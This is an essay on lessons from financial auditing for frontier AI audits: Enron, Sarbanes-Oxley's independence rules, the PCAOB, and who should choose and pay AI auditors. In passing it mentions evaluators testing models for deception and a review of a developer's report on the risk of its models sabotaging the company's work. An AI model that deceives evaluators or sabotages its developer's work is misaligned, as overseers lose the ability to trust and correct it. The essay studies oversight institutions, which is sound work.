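# Lessons from financial auditing for AI: Sarbanes-Oxley, the PCAOB and auditor independence

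## Financial audits, the Enron collapse and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they fairly state the company's financial position. US law has required audits of publicly traded companies since 1934. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after scandals at Enron and WorldCom, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee these companies' auditors. Writers on AI policy often take this regime as a model for AI audits, though much of its history concerns audits that failed. An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that makes or uses it, against stated claims, rules or standards. These writers mostly have in mind frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the best current performance, because outsiders can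 see little of how those companies test and secure their models.

### How a financial audit works

Management prepares the accounts and certifies them. An outside firm of certified accountants tests them by tracing entries back to supporting evidence and checking that the company has followed accounting standards set by a separate body. The firm publishes an opinion, which is "unqualified" if the firm has no reservations and "qualified" if it has some. Investors cannot inspect the books themselves, so they rely on that opinion when they decide what the shares are worth. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes the audit as a review of claims that management has already certified.

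The auditor's opinion offers "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a persistent "expectations gap" between the popular belief that a clean audit rules out fraud and the more modest job that auditors accept. The payment arrangement is also awkward, because the company under audit (the auditee) pays the auditor, while the people who rely on the opinion are mostly outside investors.

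Financial auditing grew out of the split between owners and managers. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern audit to 1844, when the British Parliament required directors of joint stock companies to give investors audited accounts. American companies bought audits voluntarily until 1932, when the New York Stock Exchange began requiring them from newly listed companies. Congress made the requirement federal law in 1934.

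An early failure showed how much an audit depends on what the auditor examines. The president of the drug company McKesson & Robbins, a convicted fraudster living under an alias, had put about $21 million of fictitious assets on its books. He concentrated the fraud in inventory because he knew that the auditors, Price Waterhouse, checked inventory only on paper. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, concluded in 1940 that Price Waterhouse had followed accepted practice, which did not include physically inspecting inventory. *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation* (Williams, 2021) describes this case as the origin of formal auditing standards, which the SEC left the accounting profession to write.

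### Six decades of self-regulation

That decision set the pattern until 2002, with each scandal leading to reforms that left the profession in charge. In 1970 the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt. Its auditor had known that executives were using creative accounting to maximise reported income, but kept quiet. The SEC, the stock exchange and the profession's own association responded by recommending audit committees, groups of directors who would appoint the auditor and hear from it directly. Three years later it emerged that Equity Funding, an insurance seller, had invented policies and booked the premiums as income. Its auditors had noticed unsupported figures and signed anyway, and a court sent three of them to prison.

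A Senate staff study of December 1976, the Metcalf Report, found the large accounting firms too close to their clients. According to *In the Arena*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, the report recommended an independent body much like today's PCAOB, with power to set standards, review audits and publish the failings of individual firms. The profession resisted, and the proposal failed.

From 1977, the profession offered peer review instead. Audit firms could join a section of their professional association whose members inspected one another's work, and a Public Oversight Board of prominent non-accountants supervised the process. Williams, who spent fifteen years as a deputy director at the PCAOB, considers peer review a failure, and her examples are persuasive. In the 1980s companies took to "opinion shopping", replacing an auditor who objected to their accounting with one who did not.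 Penn Square, a bank, received a qualified opinion for 1980, dismissed the firm that wrote it, and got a clean opinion from the replacement, but was insolvent three months later.

By 2002 the SEC had its own list of reasons the system had not worked: unreliable funding, inconsistent reviews of firms by other firms, voluntary membership, weak sanctions and private proceedings.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

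Enron was a Texas energy company that reported huge profits. It kept debts off its balance sheet by placing them in separate entities, which made the business look far healthier to investors than it was. According to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, senators later examined the accounting gimmicks that hid the company's debt and inflated its earnings, and Congress's joint tax committee reported that Enron had formed 3,500 entities, 441 of them in the Cayman Islands.

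Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the "Big Five" accounting firms. Andersen was also Enron's consultant. It earned about $25 million from the audit and about $27 million from consulting and other non-audit services. Brundage and colleagues see two separate problems: Andersen had to audit arrangements it had helped to design, and its internal incentives rewarded staff for keeping the client satisfied.

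The second figure is public only because of a compromise. The SEC had wanted to bar firms from selling consulting to the companies they audited. According to Multinational Monitor's *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?*, the accounting industry lobbied hard, several senators objected, and the SEC settled for little more than disclosure of the fees.

Andersen had warnings about Enron. In February 2001 its staff met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. An e-mail summarising the meeting recorded their concern that Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, was also drawing earnings from an outside partnership. They decided to keep Enron and, according to Fox News (2015), judged the risks manageable and thought fees could reach $100 million a year. In August an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, told Andersen she had serious concerns about the off-the-books deals.

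On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. The SEC opened an inquiry the next day, and Andersen's audit team learned of it on 19 October. That autumn Andersen's in-house lawyers told the team to follow the firm's document retention policy, under which staff kept only the papers that supported the audit and destroyed the rest. Under the same policy, staff were supposed to stop destroying documents once litigation was threatened. Some of the team already thought a government investigation was likely, but the shredding continued until the SEC served a subpoena, according to Mondaq (2005). Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. At a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the chair put the losses at more than 4,000 jobs and $70 billion in wealth.

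Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002, and in June a jury convicted the firm on one count of obstructing justice. Andersen gave up its US licences and rivals bought most of its practices, which reduced the Big Five accounting firms to four.

On 31 May 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction, but by then the firm was no longer viable. The trial judge had told jurors, in effect, that they could convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that it was "striking how little culpability the instructions required". The New York Times reported at the time that the ruling left open whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent.

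The criminal case against Andersen concerned the destruction of documents, so neither the verdict nor its reversal was a judgment on the audits. The case also did not test the claim that people most often draw from Enron, that consulting fees biased the auditor's judgement. The circumstances make that claim plausible, but the $25 million audit fee also gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy, and it would have had that reason even if it had sold no consulting.

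### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was a response to WorldCom as well as Enron. In April 2002 a House committee sent an auditing bill to the full House, and the SEC was preparing to replace peer review through its own rules. In late June WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen had also audited, admitted that it had misstated billions of dollars of costs. Congress finished the Act within weeks, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July. Much of its content had been proposed before. Williams notes how closely it followed the SEC's plan, and the PCAOB speech traces many of its ideas to the 25-year-old Metcalf Report.

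The Act has five parts that matter for the comparison with AI:

- It created the PCAOB, a non-profit corporation under SEC supervision, to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies.
- It barred audit firms from selling a list of non-audit services to the companies they audit, and added other rules to protect auditor independence.
- It gave the job of hiring, paying and supervising the auditor to an audit committee of independent directors, taking it away from management.
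- It required the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify the accounts personally.
- It required management to report each year on the company's internal controls, its own procedures for preventing and catching errors or misconduct, and required auditors, at larger companies, to give their own view of them.

### How the comparison reached AI

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, wrote one of the earlier papers to bring this history into AI. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) sets out a procedure for a company's own staff to audit an AI product before launch, drawing on lessons from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Its account of finance focuses on computerisation. When companies automated their bookkeeping in the 1950s, auditors went on checking by hand, "around the computer". After the Equity Funding fraud and a 1970s law against foreign bribery,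 companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had to learn to examine the systems themselves. Sarbanes-Oxley then pushed the profession towards fraud detection.

Raji and colleagues favoured internal audits of AI partly because insiders have better access. Internal auditors in finance can usually see any record and talk to anyone. Outside auditors in finance also see confidential records, but outside auditors of AI could often only send a model inputs and look at its outputs, without seeing training data or intermediate versions. The case for internal audit therefore rests partly on an access problem that financial regulation dealt with long ago, and it weakens if AI developers give outside auditors more access.

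Mökander was warier of the whole analogy. He thought it useful but said it "only goes so far", because analogies can carry unnoticed assumptions from one field into another. He drew on Michael Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997), which calls financial auditing a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. Mökander interpreted this fairly favourably, saying that orderly, open procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests. A less charitable reading is that audits can reassure investors without protecting them, as happened at Enron.

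The comparison entered US policy in March 2024 with the NTIA report, which called financial assurance an "obvious referent" for AI. In its public comment to the agency, the accounting firm PwC had urged policymakers to treat the financial reporting system as "the gold standard" for reliable information about companies. PwC is one of the four large firms that remained after Andersen collapsed, and it has a commercial interest in this view because it sells both financial audits and AI assurance. NTIA was more reserved, judging the system "relatively effective" and citing criticism by Williams, whose article opens by saying that the audit profession has "repeatedly failed". The report also lists commenters' suggestions, including an oversight board for AI auditors modeled on the PCAOB and yearly reports by public companies on their controls over AI risk, with an auditor's attestation.

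Brundage and colleagues made the fullest use of the analogy in January 2026, when they proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts with deep and secure access to non-public information would verify developers' safety and security claims and measure their practices against relevant standards. They draw both inspiration and cautionary tales from finance. The inspiration is that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive records and still publish conclusions the public can use. In the analogy, a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's behaviour and risks, corresponds to the financial statements, and the developer's safety and security measures correspond to internal controls.

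Beyond Enron, they judge that audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, and conclude that an AI regime must either say openly that it does not cover some kinds of deception or pay for much deeper checks than accountants usually make. Several of the authors work for organisations that already assess AI models and would gain from a market in audits. This may bias their case for more auditing, though it hardly explains why they dwell on how badly audits can go.

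### Third-party assessment of frontier AI

The same paper surveyed outside scrutiny of frontier developers as of January 2026 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, by its own definition, did not yet exist. Companies instead volunteered for various third-party assessments, carried out by bodies outside the developer on terms negotiated case by case. The contracts set what the assessor could see, how long it had and what it could publish. They were almost always confidential, so neither regulators nor the public could usually read them.

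Few organisations did this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together employed a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do, had between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart had substantially less. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, founded an AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards.

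Assessors had limited access to models. Most used the same interface as paying customers, and the few who saw a model before release rarely had it for more than a few weeks, and sometimes for only days. Developers occasionally changed the model during testing. Assessors mainly tested models' capabilities, especially in biology, chemistry, cyberattack and deception. The authors knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture, although a financial auditor would treat an organisation's internal controls as part of the audit.

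Other reviews were more thorough. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, METR reviewed Anthropic's methods and evidence. In a related analysis, METR read an unredacted safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count the sabotage review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four assurance levels.

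OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside assessors. Google DeepMind used them but did not usually name them, while Meta, Mistral and xAI used them less consistently. The paper found no case of third-party testing of a Chinese system before its release.

Most of this resembles the SEC's 2002 list. Participation was voluntary, the terms were private, and methods differed between assessors. Philanthropy and the developers themselves funded the work. An assessor who published unwelcome findings risked losing access to the next model. Andersen's partners had faced similar pressure, but no law required an AI developer to hire a replacement. In that respect the field was closer to American accounting before 1932 than to the peer review system that Enron discredited.

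The main push to make independent outside evaluation mandatory came from Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to it, provided they can find a qualified assessor. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign and comply with the code are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

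## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and what else the auditor may sell

An audit firm that has advised a company on its accounts may later have to judge its own advice, as Andersen did at Enron. A firm that sells only audits can still go easy on a client it fears losing. Auditors who have worked with the same managers for years may trust them too readily, or hope for a job with them. Congress dealt with these problems separately, in sections 201 to 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it left companies paying for their own audits.

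### The independence rules in Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 201 bans audit firms from selling certain non-audit services to the companies they audit: bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management and personnel functions, brokerage and investment banking, and legal or expert work unrelated to the audit. The PCAOB can add to the list. Many of these services would leave auditors checking figures or systems that their own colleagues had produced. A firm can still sell consulting to companies it does not audit, and it can sell tax advice to companies it does audit if the company's audit committee approves first.

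Under section 202, the audit committee must approve in advance nearly every service the auditor provides. The committee also hires the auditor, so a finance chief who dislikes the auditor's objections can no longer simply replace the firm, as companies did when opinion shopping. Section 204 requires the auditor to tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it discussed with management and which one it preferred.

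Two further rules limit familiarity between auditors and their clients. Section 203 requires the lead partner and the reviewing partner to leave a client after five years, though the firm may stay indefinitely. Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

Under all of these rules, the company still pays its auditor. The audit committee consists of the company's own directors, and it pays the auditor with the company's funds. The same Act funds the PCAOB differently, through a compulsory fee on public companies. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) favour extending this precedent to AI. Congress also rejected a stronger rule to limit familiarity between auditors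 and clients, which would have made companies change audit firms periodically. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of such a requirement, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally altered the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Evidence on payment, consulting and rotation

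The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors were not taking them.

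Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the regulator, covering 473 plants. The evaluation funder 3ie puts the treatment group at 233. For those plants the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they tied the auditor's pay to accuracy.

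Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

In the control group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new arrangements cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Treatment plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked in both groups at once reported more honestly at the treatment plants, which suggests that the arrangements themselves produced the change, rather than a better selection of auditors.

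Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment. They have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The re-checks may also have mattered a great deal, and they depended on a quantity that a second team could measure a few weeks later. In an AI audit, a second team could repeat some measurements, such as a test of what a fixed version of a model can do, but it could not re-measure a judgement about a company's safety culture in the same way. The trial is evidence against relying on rotation alone, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit and a large share of the reports were still false.

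The evidence on consulting is more divided. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in many industries. It cites Causholli and colleagues (2014), who found that auditors did lower-quality work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. It also cites a study of private car-emissions testing stations, where stations with more chances to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. A third study found that selling other services could lower the quality of statutory audits but had no effect on expert reports for takeover targets.

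On the other side, the law professor Roberta Romano reviewed the research on accounting firms in 2005 and found that most studies did not show consulting lowering audit quality. Both results could be right, because a study that compares audit quality with the consulting fees a client already pays will miss an auditor who is lenient in the hope of future sales. Still, the statistical case for section 201 is weaker than the fame of the Enron scandal would suggest. The better reason for the ban is the principle that nobody should audit their own work, which does not depend on those studies.

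Familiarity seems to make auditors more lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which Raji and colleagues also cite, found that inspectors were less strict with factories they had inspected before. It is less clear whether rotating auditors solves this. One study of partner rotation in financial audits found few benefits overall, although companies corrected more past accounts in the first two years after a new partner arrived, which may mean that the new partners found old errors. Rotation also loses knowledge, because an auditor can take a long time to learn how a complicated company works.

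The audit profession speaks well of the rules. In *Independence as the Foundation for Trust in an Evolving Market*, McCracken (2026) calls the Act a "defining moment" and its principles foundational to audit quality, but offers no data. McCracken is a partner at Deloitte, one of the four large firms that work under these rules.

### Applying the rules to AI audits

Early audits of AI hiring tools show how much a company can shape its own audit without changing the findings. Pymetrics, which sold tests for screening job applicants, agreed to what its auditors called a "cooperative audit", in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions. HireVue, which sells software for assessing candidates, commissioned its audit from the consulting company ORCAA, controlled the scope, and publicized the audit through its own channels. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure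 agreement.

Raji and colleagues think these arrangements compromised the auditors' independence. But a ban on consulting, a rotation rule and a waiting period would not have prevented any of them. Those rules work in finance because law and professional standards already determine what an audit covers and require the opinion to be public. In AI, the contract between the auditor and the company being audited usually determines what the audit covers and whether the opinion is published.

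Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standard contract terms alongside rules modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley. The terms would set minimum requirements for access, independence and reporting, so that a developer could not shop for the most accommodating auditor. Audit firms would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. Lead auditors could hold no direct shares in the developer they audit, and the rest of the team would disclose theirs. Cooling-off periods would apply both to auditors joining a developer and to a developer's staff becoming auditors. Section 206 covers only auditors joining a company they audited, but moves in the other direction may matter more in AI, where many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for developers.

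The same shortage leads them to allow exceptions. A recent employee of a developer could work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but could not lead it. They recognise that the official lead might then be in charge in name only while the subcontractor does the real work, so they suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. A strict ban on consulting would also cause more difficulty in AI than in accounting, because a company that cannot buy advice from its auditor can easily find another accounting firm, while an AI developer may find only two or three organisations that know how to test for a particular danger.

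Evaluators have started to write their own rules. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and forbids payment that depends on the results. SecureBio, a forum member that tests models for biological risks, has described how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses the arrangement in each public report. Developers see the report before publication and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

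These terms would have prevented much of what went wrong at HireVue. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and a developer can still choose the evaluator, pay it, and not invite it back. Disclosure lets readers discount a biased report, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's incentive to please the developer.

In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture, with a practice built around Claude models and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture will therefore evaluate models that it also helps other businesses adopt.

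A word-for-word copy of section 201 would miss this conflict, because the section restricts what an auditor sells to the company it audits, and Accenture's Claude practice serves other customers. The broader rule against close relationships between financial auditors and their clients fits the case better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better than this arrangement.

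The familiarity problem is also acute for evaluators who work inside a developer every day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests rotating them to reduce familiarity bias and the risk of capture. The case for rotation is stronger here than for an accountant who visits a few times a year, but rotation also loses more, since an embedded evaluator's main advantage is knowing the company well.

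### Too few clients to be independent of any one

Some audit regimes limit the share of an audit firm's annual fees that may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. AI auditors would struggle to meet either limit. Even if every client paid the same, a firm would need at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit.

In describing who takes part in outside assessment, Brundage and colleagues name six developers outside China: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. A single firm that audited all six for equal fees, and did nothing else, would have a monopoly and still break both limits, because each client would supply a sixth of its income. If two firms split the market evenly, each client would supply a third of its auditor's income. The largest developer would probably need the most expensive audit, so its auditor would depend on it even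 more. Chinese developers are also possible clients, but data laws and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from working with them.

An audit firm can meet the fee limit by earning enough from other work. A firm that audits three frontier developers for equal fees must earn at least 70% of its income elsewhere under a 10% limit, or 55% under a 15% limit. Large consulting and accounting firms can do that easily, but most small specialist evaluators cannot. A fee limit would favour the firms most likely to have other business ties to AI developers. Accenture is big enough to pass any such test, but its Claude practice would still be a conflict of interest.

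Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit but don't say what it should be. But relaxing the rule has a drawback. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies diverged more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

There are also few experts without ties to the industry. The specialised evaluators have small staffs, and many experts elsewhere own shares in the developers. Barring all shareholders could leave too few auditors, and those with shares in a private developer would find them hard to sell quickly. Even someone who owns no shares directly may hold some through an index fund.

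### Central funds and regulators

If auditors have too few potential clients to be independent of each one, the alternative is to stop developers from choosing and paying them. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. Few working examples of this involve private auditors. Among the ten third-party audit schemes in their US survey, the auditee chose and paid a private auditor in six, including financial audits. In the other four, which include nursing home inspections, a regulator chose the auditor and public bodies did the auditing. The Gujarat trial is valuable partly because it tested a combination missing from the survey, private auditors with public assignment.

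Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for AI, in which government-licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would check AI developers. A law would make developers pay into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the IVO. The administrator would compare prices only among bidders that had shown they were technically competent. A developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the IVO as it completed each stage of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

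The law is essential to the plan. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is funded through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. Meta does not pay the board members directly, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. A voluntary fund for AI audits could similarly depend on the companies that contribute to it. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for a fund that would also select and pay assessors, supplemented by philanthropic donations.

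A compulsory fund is vulnerable because it depends heavily on its administrator. If the administrator chooses auditors badly, or falls under the influence of developers or of the auditors it pays, a whole industry's audits suffer at once. Kalkar and colleagues would have an outside body approve the administrator's budget and fees, but they acknowledge that many of the institutions they describe do not yet exist.

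Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person", and can appoint the reviewer itself at the firm's expense. This is less thorough than a central fund but easier to set up, and it removes the main threat to an auditor's judgement if the firm cannot dismiss the reviewer. The Gujarat trial did not test having a public body assign auditors while firms pay them directly, so it is unknown whether this method would work as well as the Gujarat package.

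### Insurers as the paying client

A third option is to have auditors answer to insurers. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers this to letting developers choose their own IVOs, as they would under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. He expects IVOs chosen this way to compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil argues that the usual remedy, revoking the licences of lax IVOs, would require a regulator able to second-guess technical judgements, and that a government with such a regulator would have much less reason to use private verifiers at all.

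Weil would instead make developers carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would pay more in claims than it expected, so it would want an honest assessment and could hire specialists to make one. It could also demand safety improvements as a condition of cover. The government would only have to set a minimum level of cover and check that insurers were solvent. His main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing body that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings with faulty wiring burned. An essay from the Institute for Law and AI describes similar incentives in car insurance, where insurers promote safety training and monitor driving because fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

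Some supporters of IVOs share Weil's concern about who chooses the auditor. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* ranks an OpenAI proposal below two rival plans because it would let developers hire their own auditor. Fathom, a non-profit that turned the IVO idea into model legislation, wants government-licensed evaluators with protections for their financial independence.

The best reply to Weil is that insurers need verification before they can provide it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see how their customers use and govern AI, or whether the safeguards they claim actually exist. It points to cyber insurance, which took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security. Weil expects insurers to charge more when a developer's risks are hard to assess,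 which would reward openness. That could work, but the developer still chooses its insurer. One that asks fewer questions may offer a lower price, and only the prospect of large claims discourages insurers from competing this way.

That prospect is weakest for the worst disasters. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer, a small change in its likelihood has little effect on the price of cover. Weil concedes this, and says that insurers would then have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, and he would keep public oversight for the most extreme risks. But that oversight would need much of the government expertise that he thought the IVO model could not count on. His fallback argument is that the same precautions, such as security against model theft and close monitoring of AI agents, often prevent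 both ordinary and extreme harms. This is plausible for those examples, but less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since an insurer might see no claims of that kind until the disaster.

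## Who oversees the auditors: the PCAOB and proposals for an AI equivalent

Independence rules do little unless someone checks that auditors follow them and do competent work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved that job from peer reviewers to the PCAOB, and many proposals for overseeing AI auditors copy the PCAOB in some form. The PCAOB has probably made audits better, but events since 2025 have shown how much it depends on the government in power.

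### How the PCAOB works

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a US public company. The board also writes auditing standards, which specify the procedures auditors must carry out, the evidence they need and how they must document it. Its staff inspect samples of finished audits to see whether firms followed the standards. When they find misconduct, the board can fine a firm or an individual auditor, or bar them from auditing public companies.

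The vast majority of PCAOB staff work on inspections. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), inspectors must visit firms with 100 or more public clients every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. A former board member writing for the Cato Institute reports that inspectors examined 930 audits at 232 firms in 2024. They choose most audits for their apparent risk and some at random, as Ho and Flook report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

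The firm then receives a draft report and has 30 days to contest it with the board. After the board finalizes the report, the firm can ask the SEC to review the findings before they become public. The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection, but criticisms of a firm's quality control stay confidential for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems in that time. In March the PCAOB (2026) released such criticisms of a firm that had not fixed the problems within the 12 months.

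The PCAOB regulates auditors, but it is legally a private non-profit corporation. More than 8,400 public companies, as well as brokerages, must pay fees to fund it, so it doesn't need money from Congress each year. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget, rules and standards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows only two of the five to be accountants, to stop the profession from controlling the board.

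Congress also tried to protect the members from dismissal by allowing the SEC to remove them only for good cause. The president could likewise remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the executive branch. It struck down the board members' protection, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will.

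### What inspections find

Research suggests that inspections improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the US and found that those open to PCAOB inspection did better work than those in countries where the PCAOB could not inspect them. The comparison is more convincing because auditors could not simply opt out of inspection, but countries that keep inspectors away may differ in other ways that affect audits. Raji and colleagues cite another study, which found that inspections improved quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

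The usual measure of a firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
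| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. Across all firms, the rate was 39% in 2024, down from 46% a year earlier, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Inspectors found faults in about half of the audits they examined at eight mid-sized firms, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

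These rates overstate how common deficiencies are in audits generally, because inspectors look for risky audits. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. An auditor who never checked a company's inventory has done a deficient audit even if all the inventory was there.

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year, and a CLS Blue Sky Blog article doubts that better auditing explains all of it. The earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and the article puts the odds of such a large fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB published an analysis of the previous year's improvement but not of this one. It also dated the four firms' reports across nine weeks, after giving all four the same date the year before. The article suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed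 findings after firms objected, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

The odds also depend on inspectors having chosen audits in the same way both years. A shift towards easier audits could have lowered the rate without any pressure from the firms. The public cannot tell these explanations apart, so an overseer that works confidentially can have much the same credibility problem as the auditors it inspects.

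The former board member makes nearly the opposite complaint, that inspectors were strict about the wrong things. In this account, they marked audits as deficient because a firm had not documented a step in the prescribed way, even when it had reached the right conclusion. Deficiency rates rose while companies corrected their past accounts less often, so inspectors may have been measuring paperwork. The worry is reasonable, but corrections could also have fallen because fewer people were finding errors. The former board member also objects that 27% of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor infractions such as late forms. Those cases produced only 6% of the fines, which suggests that the board reserved heavy penalties for more serious misconduct.

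KPMG cheated to improve its poor inspection results. It hired PCAOB employees who brought confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and another employee still at the PCAOB leaked more. KPMG staff then revised the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. The case suggests that KPMG took inspections seriously, but also that inspecting a sample of audits doesn't reveal the quality of a firm's work if the firm knows which audits will be chosen. An AI overseer would find such leaks harder to prevent, because it would hire from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the developers.

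### The struggle over the board since 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The former board member supports such a merger, arguing that it would give Congress control of the budget and subject audit regulation to the rules for federal agencies.

The SEC changed the board without a new law by replacing all but one of its members. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Canadian Accountant, while board members' salaries fell by roughly half and the fee on companies and brokerages fell by 18.4%, to $306 million. Demetrios Logothetis became chair in February 2026 and soon outlined plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the board said it would close its Office of the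 Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

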